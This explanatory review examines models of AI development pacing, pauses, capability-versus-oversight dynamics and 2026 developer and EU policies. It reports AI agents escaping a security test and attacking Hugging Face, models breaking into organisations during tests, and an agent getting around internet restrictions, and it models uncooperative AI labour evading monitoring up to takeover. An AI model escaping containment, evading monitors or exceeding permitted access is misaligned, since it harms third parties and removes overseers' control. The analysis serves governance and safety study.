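Researchers who model the timing of AI development disagree most about how much harm delay does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that it does great harm because people alive today may die before superintelligence could save them. Bostrom's models count only effects on existing people, and allow for progress in safety research, differences in quality of life and a lower weight on distant benefits. He concludes that developing superintelligence is often worth even a high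 probability of catastrophe.

In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises existing people's life expectancy at any risk of failure up to about 97%. If failure kills everyone at once, success must multiply remaining life expectancy about 33-fold (1/0.03) for that to hold. If success only doubled it, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%.

For many settings of the models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A late pause depends heavily on the warning system, because developers have to recognise that they are close to superintelligence while they can still stop.

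A model's results depend at least as much on whose interests it counts as on its equations. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, so its results give no weight to people who might be born later. It says that an overall judgement would have to include other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

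*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports the surprising result that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. In that model, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. A developer's estimate of F and M may therefore differ from the public's, which is a reason not to let the developer alone set the warning level.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to hold a pause of fixed length. Developers study safety during the pause, then resume the same development path. The paper compares the later risk that the new knowledge removes with the risk that people remain exposed to during the pause. If the safety research yields nothing, the pause only adds exposure.

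An early pause reduces risk for more of the remaining development time. Suppose 12 months of development remain, each with a 1% risk, and safety research done during a pause reduces the risk of every later month by a quarter. A pause at the start removes about 3 percentage points of total risk, compared with about 1.5 points for a pause halfway through. The later pause can still be better if stronger AI systems have made safety research more than twice as productive by then, or if knowledge from an early pause becomes less useful as the systems change.

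The model favours learning first if research is equally productive throughout and its results stay fully useful. However, the model's comparison omits the possibility that safety research also speeds up capability research. This matters because a method that makes a system easier to control may also make it more useful.

Competition limits how long a developer can pause alone. In the main calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leader starts six months ahead and can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The figure is almost the same (11.9 months) if full-speed development to the end of the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18. This similarity is only weak evidence for the 12-month figure, because the calibration sets the follower's catch-up time to 12 months. The model also assumes that a pause takes effect immediately.

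If the 12-month estimate is about right, a leader that needs 18 months to build a safeguard can't do all the work while pausing alone. It has to start at least six months before the pause or persuade its rival to pause too.

### Controlling growth from inside the data centre

Jafari and colleagues propose an automatic control scheme instead of a single decision to pause. At fixed intervals, the controller reads the site's meters and estimates capability from benchmark losses.

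It then adjusts levers such as the power cap and the evaluation gate. Each lever has a minimum, a maximum and a limit on how fast it can move.

The central theorem concerns an upper limit a(A) on the growth rate:

dA/dt ≤ a(A), with ∫ dA / a(A) = ∞ from A₀ to ∞

If the controls keep growth below such a limit, capability can't become infinite at a finite date.

For a data centre, the limit has the same form as in the certificate, Φ(A) · φ̄, where the constant φ̄ is the ceiling on power, memory and bandwidth. If Φ(A) = A and φ̄ is 0.69 per year, capability can double at most once a year. Halving φ̄ lengthens the minimum doubling time to two years.

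The theorem assumes that a suitable control policy exists. Jafari and colleagues omit the controller's design "for brevity", including how it would estimate capability between measurements and throttle jobs. An operator therefore can't tell from the paper how far to lower the power cap after a worrying benchmark result. The controller would also often have to act on old capability estimates, because a thorough test may take weeks.

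The omitted parts include a method for keeping capability below a chosen finite level, which is probably the part a regulator would want most. According to the theorem, capability also stays bounded whenever a(A) has an upper limit, but this doesn't follow. If the growth rate can't exceed one unit a year, capability can still rise by one unit every year forever.

### What the guarantee is worth

Capability can grow far too fast while remaining finite. If it doubled every week, it would rise by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year, yet this would count as safe under the theorem because exponential growth never reaches infinity. Ord's tenfold speed-up would also count as safe, although a system whose capability had been doubling annually would then improve 1,024-fold in a year.

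The theorem doesn't help anyone choose a power cap either. If Φ(A) = A, any finite cap, whether one gigawatt or a thousand, prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time. If Φ(A) = A², the theorem gives no guarantee under any cap, and along the limiting curve halving the cap only doubles the time A takes to reach infinity.

Some finite cap is necessary, however, as one of Jafari and colleagues' own case studies shows. In it, the capital that pays for computing becomes infinite at a finite date. They conclude that capability stays finite as long as the feedback exponent is at most 1, but their equations imply the opposite. For example, suppose dA/dt = CA, where computing power C grows as 1/(1 − t) and capability A starts at 1. The exponent is exactly 1, yet the solution, A = 1/(1 − t), becomes infinite at t = 1, which an operator who checked only the exponent would miss.

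Power places a physical ceiling on computation, but that ceiling is very distant. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals k_B · T · ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a site that used one gigawatt for computation could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

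For comparison, Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. A gigawatt of these chips would perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Even if every operation erased 1,000 bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 240,000 times that rate, or nearly 18 doublings, at the same power. Cooling and conversion losses lower this maximum only slightly on this scale.

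Bandwidth ceilings are much closer to what existing sites can do, but operators can raise them by installing new equipment. All the ceilings also depend on the capability gained per bit, which better algorithms raise. The guarantee would require knowing the maximum gain per bit for every algorithm that researchers might still invent.

A cap on inputs is more useful for gaining time. Suppose that each year training computation grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then doubles every 3.2 months. If a regulator freezes training computation and algorithms keep improving at that rate, effective compute doubles every 7.6 months. A threshold three doublings away would then be about 23 months off instead of 10. A power cap would gain less time, since newer chips perform more computation per watt.

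Effective compute also leaves out some of what makes a system capable in use. A cap on training does not prevent a model that people already use from gaining capability through a better harness. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) argues that gains from outside the model require a wider set of controls. It recommends better metrics for these gains, monitoring after release and more work on forecasting, but concedes that some of the alternatives may be impractical.

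### Models of capability against oversight

The same level of capability can be safe or dangerous depending on how well people can supervise the system. EleutherAI models this by dividing the AI labour that builds new AI systems into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct later systems, while uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee. Each pool produces more of its own kind of labour in the next generation.

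The cooperative pool also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Monitoring tools find and fix part of the misbehaviour, but deliberate evasion and the growing complexity of AI systems hide the rest.

With the model's central settings, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. The result depends most on leakage and on how effectively uncooperative labour reproduces itself. According to the companion post, raising that effectiveness by only 3–4% leads to a full takeover in the model. The share would fall to just under 10% if leakage were halved, if uncooperative labour were about 30% less effective at reproducing itself, or if detection and repair were 3 to 6 times as effective.

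Nobody has good values for these parameters. The model treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, but at present almost none of it is, and no data show how fast this will change. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* puts little weight on the predictions for this reason. The model's sensitivity still shows that a monitoring programme would have to measure self-reproduction to within a few per cent to distinguish the outcomes.

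The simulations also suggest there might be little time to act. In the median failing run, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour begins to contribute as much to AI development as human labour. In the fastest failing run, this takes about five months. If the first warning came when the two contributions were equal, the ten-month delay in the earlier example would be about five months too long for the fastest run.

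Observed misbehaviour gives only a partial warning. In the model, every safe run has an unsafe counterpart that looks almost the same, but many unsafe runs don't look like any safe run. A high level of observed misbehaviour is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a low level is of safety.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends running new tests on old models to find out how much current tests miss. Developers would have to archive the models, the harnesses and records of how they used them. A commenter on the companion post notes that a newer test may report more misbehaviour because it produces more false positives. Auditors would have to track the false-positive rate before treating a rise in reported misbehaviour as real.

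The companion post also sketches a warning system with three zones. Green is the target, orange is a buffer in which developers have to correct course, and red means the risk is too high or the measurements are failing. The buffer has to be wide enough to cover the delays in measuring and responding. Suppose red begins at an uncooperative share of 10%, the share can rise by one percentage point a month, the total delay is three months and the measurement error is two points. Orange then has to begin at 5%. With a ten-month delay, orange would have to begin below zero, so no buffer would be wide enough.

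Such a system could help preserve a safe state but couldn't show that the starting state was safe. The author doesn't claim that its readings would be accurate in the red zone, where uncooperative AI systems might be strong enough to corrupt them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the contest between capability and oversight as a single gap:

G = C_AI − C_control

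C_AI is the capability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, restrict and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this is true by definition and is not evidence that capability is outpacing control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate G.

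Even if the gap could be measured, knowing whether it is widening or narrowing wouldn't be enough to judge safety. Suppose control becomes inadequate once the gap reaches 10. Narrowing the gap from 30 to 20 would still leave control inadequate, and the gap could widen from 2 to 5 without reaching that threshold.

Their comparison of two time intervals is easier to use, because an inspector can check both from dated records without any scale of capability. One is the time between important changes to a deployed system, and the other is the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. If a developer changes a system every two months but takes three months to assess each change, one at a time, it will make six changes in a year and assess only four. This may not cause harm, because existing safeguards may cover the changes or the developer may wait before deploying them.

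### Limits on inputs, speed and level

A regulator or a developer can limit what goes into AI development, how fast capability rises or how high it gets. These limits require very different measurements.

| Limit | What someone has to measure | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as power or training computation | electricity, chips and running time | better algorithms and harnesses, unreported sites |
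| Speed, such as a maximum rise per month | capability at two dates, on an agreed scale | a large jump between tests |
| Level, such as a halt once a system can do a stated task | performance on that task | poor elicitation, dangerous skills missing from the list |

Input limits are the easiest to check, because inspectors can use meters and hardware records instead of capability tests. Setting the limit is harder, because it requires an estimate of what a system could do with those inputs, and that estimate goes out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a regulator would have to cut the computation limit to a third after one year and a ninth after two to hold effective compute constant. The published range for efficiency growth is 1.5 to 10 times a year, so the right limit after one year could be anywhere from two thirds to one tenth of the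 original.

Measurement error makes a speed limit on capability growth hard to enforce. Suppose the limit is 20% a month, capability is growing at exactly that rate, and each measurement has an independent error of about 10%. In nine cases out of ten, the measured change over one month would be between a fall of 5% and a rise of about 50%. Measured over six months, the estimated monthly rate would be between 15% and 25%. That is accurate enough to catch a large violation, but a developer could exceed the limit for most of the six months before anyone noticed.

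The units of a speed limit also depend on the scale. A limit on effective compute can be set as a percentage, but a limit on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to be set in points per month because the index has no natural zero.

For a level limit, testers only have to establish whether the system can do the stated task under good elicitation, with a reasonable number of attempts. The main weakness is that a system may pass the level between tests. A developer therefore has to set a warning level below the limit, which requires at least a rough estimate of the doubling time. If the safeguard is already working before the system gets close to the limit, the developer no longer has to allow for response time in the warning rule, and an error in the doubling time matters much less.

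Developers can combine these measurements, using records of computation to schedule tests and a level limit to decide when to stop. A speed limit is most useful when nobody can respond any faster, because it is the only one of the three that directly restricts how many doublings can occur before the response takes effect.

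## How developers and regulators use capability forecasts

The rules in force at the end of 2026 rely mostly on tests of existing systems. A few also depend on expected capabilities. In November, Anthropic declared one of its thresholds met because of what it expected from future models. The company policies in the table and the EU code of practice are voluntary.

| Rule | What it tracks | Present or future | Who measures | What follows |
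|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | pace of AI progress, or whether AI could replace its researchers | both | Anthropic | a stronger safety argument, and a delay in some circumstances |
| OpenAI's self-improvement levels | help that AI gives researchers, or time per generation of models | present | OpenAI | security controls, then a halt until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind's research thresholds | pace of AI progress, or automation of research teams | present, with early-warning tests | Google DeepMind | tighter security and a safety review |
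| EU AI Act | training computation | both | the developer | notice to the European Commission, then duties to assess and reduce risk |
| EU code of practice | expected date of the next risk tier | future | the developer | the estimate goes into the developer's safety framework |

### Anthropic's early rules on effective compute

Anthropic once had a testing rule similar to those that growth models could support. Its first policy, from 2023, required the company to test its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also after every three months of improvements made after the main training. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company extended the three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. If effective compute doubles every 3.2 months, it grows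 fourfold in 6.4 months, so with the six-month interval both conditions would have required a test at about the same time.

The first policy also required a buffer. Tests had to show that a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level, or about eight months of growth at the same rate. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to show this. Its methods couldn't predict the buffer confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It dropped the sixfold figure and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance. The company thought the risk was small as long as capability improved smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

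Under Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. At the rate above, effective compute grows about 3.7-fold in six months. If progress became twice as fast, it would grow more than 13-fold in that time, and the old rule would have automatically required earlier testing. The new policy partly compensates by requiring a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

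Anthropic previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously defends the change on the ground that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including the loss of its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. If Anthropic would not have stopped, the old promise gave false comfort, but outsiders have still lost a standard they could hold the company to.

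### What counts as a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's models would meet its current threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They would also meet it if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably came from automating the research.

For the second, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. It compares this with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation, not just more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

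Anthropic explains doubling with an example. If developers use three times as much computation in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it normally would in two.

This is more demanding than it looks. If computation still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81, and that is three years of normal algorithmic progress. In Jones's research equation, with λ = 0.5 for duplicated effort, research labour would have to increase ninefold to triple the pace. A fourfold increase would only double the pace of algorithmic progress. Effective compute would then grow 27-fold, which in doublings is one and a half times the normal rate. So Anthropic's staff could be right that AI makes them four times as productive while the company is still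 below its threshold. (The value of λ is invented, and a higher one would bring the threshold closer.)

Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times. In February it asked whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress.

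The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI's help only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose that without AI, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have fallen from 14 points a year to 7 because ideas had become harder to find, and that AI help kept it at 14. AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the index would still rise in a straight line. Under the revised policy, this doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that if the two effects keep offsetting each other, the trend may well continue instead of accelerating. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

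Nobody can now observe the first baseline, because the leading developers all use AI in their research. Analysts have to estimate how fast progress would have been without it, and careful estimates could easily differ by enough to change the result.

### From measured models to expected ones

Anthropic tracks the pace of its models' progress on its own version of the Epoch index. For the release of Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier models, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was about one point above it, within the error.

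A single jump like Mythos Preview's has several possible explanations. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the model may have been larger than earlier ones, in which case later models might fall back towards a slower pace. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's. The result for Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the matter, because that model was less capable than Mythos Preview and Anthropic therefore left it out when calculating how fast the frontier was moving.

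In September, Anthropic still found that its models had not crossed the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the model's ability to do AI research at or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1 and "far from substituting" for the company's researchers. Internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and external testing was consistent with that finding. Requiring the doubling to be sustained makes false alarms from one unusually good model less likely, but it also delays confirmation. If the pace doubled today and Anthropic needed six months to be sure, its models would make a normal year's progress in the meantime.

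The findings changed within a few weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | below an earlier research threshold, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | below the threshold |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | below the threshold |
| 2 November | the company's overall progress | may meet the threshold "imminently" |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | below the threshold, with uncertainty |
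| 10 November | expected future models and overall progress | threshold met |

The last finding comes from a filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based it on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". He points out that this is compatible with the finding for Mythos 5.2, which concerns a single model rather than where the research is going. METR's assessment of 5 November had also estimated that the pace at Anthropic had about doubled.

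The determination is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer applying a threshold based on a forecast. This is sensible if safeguards take months to build. But the sentence Zinner quotes contains no growth equation, expected rate or date, so outsiders cannot check that sentence alone against later results. They could check a published forecast of, for example, the company's index score in June 2027, with an interval.

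According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise one in time in future. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities and tendencies with scale as a limitation of its safety assessment.

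### What follows from Anthropic's finding

Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop any training. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of critical development work, use AI systems to search those logs for problems, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further. Developers at this level should be able to argue strongly that neither users nor insiders could use the models for catastrophic harm, and that the models are unlikely to cause such harm on their own.

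Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at that level of capability has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker.

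The first situation is hard to establish because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The second would require strong evidence about the safety work of every competitor. The policy allows the company to pause in other circumstances but doesn't require it to.

It is also unclear whether a finding about future models triggers the policy's rule on outside review. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the research threshold. The policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. The company could resolve the uncertainty by treating the November finding as enough to trigger the rule.

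### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company complete a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

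That last condition measures something close to Ord's generation time, so it largely avoids the problem of choosing a capability scale, though someone still has to decide how large an improvement counts as a generation. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before meeting the condition, which is some 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. A company whose progress had sped up threefold would be past Anthropic's twofold threshold and well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, although the two thresholds use different baselines.

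OpenAI intends the superhuman scientist to be the early sign, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defines how such a system would differ from AI that is already superhuman at narrow tasks. The post also notes that, according to the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested for biological and cyber risks but none evaluated self-improvement. The lack of outside evaluation is the more serious problem, because a vague definition does more harm when only the developer interprets it.

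OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, even one it never plans to release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified those safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the levels may change.

The May 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The February 2025 version included a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In the September 2025 version, the threshold no longer includes that number and applies once a model has already accelerated progress substantially compared with historical rates. This change makes the threshold easier to defend with evidence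 but less useful as a warning.

A second threshold applies to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at comparable cost. Google DeepMind also uses early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the research thresholds, this review covers large-scale internal use as well as public release.

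### Forecasts in European law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The duty to notify can therefore depend on a forecast of training compute, but not on a forecast of capabilities.

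A developer can make this forecast with a short calculation. Suppose it plans to use 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at best, and expects to achieve 40% of that speed. The run will perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and pass the threshold in just under three days. The Act's preamble notes that developers allocate computing power well in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold.

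A developer whose model crosses the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it can continue training. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers could after three years reach the same capability with about 4% of the computation, without having to notify the Commission. The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators.

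Developers who sign the code of practice have to forecast capability itself. They have to divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, may draw on surveys and joint forecasts, and have to state their assumptions and uncertainties.

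This is the only rule in the table that requires a date, but the date doesn't have to be useful. An interval as wide as the RE-Bench forecast's, from August 2025 to May 2033, would comply if the developer justified it. The code also sets no penalty for being wrong, which is reasonable because a penalty would encourage even wider intervals. A better remedy would be to publish the estimates and compare them with the dates when models reached the tiers.

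Under the code, developers also gather information about general trends. The code suggests that they forecast algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy, which are the inputs of the causal models described earlier. Developers must also leave a safety margin for capability gained after an assessment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It has no separate tier for faster AI research, although faster research could lead models to reach all the others sooner.

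### What triggered the pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company gave two reasons for its concern. In July, its AI agents had escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was also preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in computer security.

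Neither development was a forecast from a growth model. In early August, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The company cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as a further reason for urgency, but gave no figure for the rate of progress in that passage.

Other pauses also followed incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It then announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and other work that involved tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access during a training run.

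Unlike a growth forecast, an incident can provide a reason to stop that doesn't depend on a capability scale, a doubling time or an assumption about the future. But it comes after the harm has begun, and it may not show which threshold a model has crossed. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the July attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system.

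On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and to improve alignment before the run began.

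The delay came soon after the company's finding about future models, but Mathur reports unfinished safeguards as the reason and does not mention a predicted growth curve. The delay is still closer to the warning rule than the summer pauses were, because the company acted before the model existed. If effective compute doubles every 3.2 months, the six-week delay covers a little under half a doubling. The time needed depends on the safeguards, and Anthropic has said it may extend the delay.

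### Proposals to pace development

Anthropic has asked for broader restraint since at least June. That month, it wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) notes that he distinguished this from stopping all training. He discussed a coordinated pause between countries but thought it hard to achieve soon.

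His November essay proposed five principles for legislation. They would need very different measurements.

| Principle | What someone would have to measure or predict |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training or internal use | what the planned model will be able to do |
| Independent tests and audits | performance on stated tasks |
| Evaluators with access like that of employees | compliance with safety procedures |
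| Limits on recursive self-improvement | when and how AI systems do AI research |
| Control over the pace of development | change in capability between two dates |

The first principle is the hardest to apply, because a safety case for a training run can't draw on tests of the finished model, which doesn't exist yet. Forecasts of loss and average scores could support part of the argument. Forecasts of particular dangerous skills are much less reliable, so a regulator would probably have to approve the run in stages and require new tests at each one. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block training as well as release, so they could enforce these stages.

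Anthropic is trying out one limit on recursive self-improvement. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, from a Russian technology site, reports that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company won't use it for research on more powerful ones, though it can still use it for safety research.

An inspector could check compliance with this rule using dated records. The rule also sets a minimum generation time. If every round of improvement needs a new frontier model and takes at least 14 days, infinitely many rounds would take infinite time, so by Ord's theorem capability can't become infinite at a finite date through that loop.

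The rule would lengthen a 120-day round to 134 days at most, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If rounds had shrunk to 16 days, it could nearly double their length. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is a good property in a safeguard. However, as reported, it applies to newly trained models, so it wouldn't slow an existing model that was improving its own harness.

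### The case against slowing down

Anthropic makes the main argument against slowing down alone. It reasons in its scaling policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. After a White House agreement on AI in September, the company said "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that appears on Calvin's list.

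The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often a few months apart, and he put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. On those figures, a developer in the lead could delay for weeks without falling behind, but it would probably lose the lead if it delayed for a year, unless its rivals waited too.

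The argument also weakens if competitors agree to slow down together, and those who make it don't always act as if they want such an agreement. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Exame notes that the company released new versions of its most advanced models in November, two months after Amodei called for restraint. His proposal allowed training to continue, so the releases don't contradict it, but they make it harder for a rival to tell whether Anthropic is slowing down.

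President Trump objects to government restraint more generally. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and shortly before that he had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Without government enforcement, each company would have to judge from outside whether the others were keeping to an agreed pace. Release dates are poor evidence of a company's pace, so the companies would have to exchange records of their training runs or let the same auditors inspect them.
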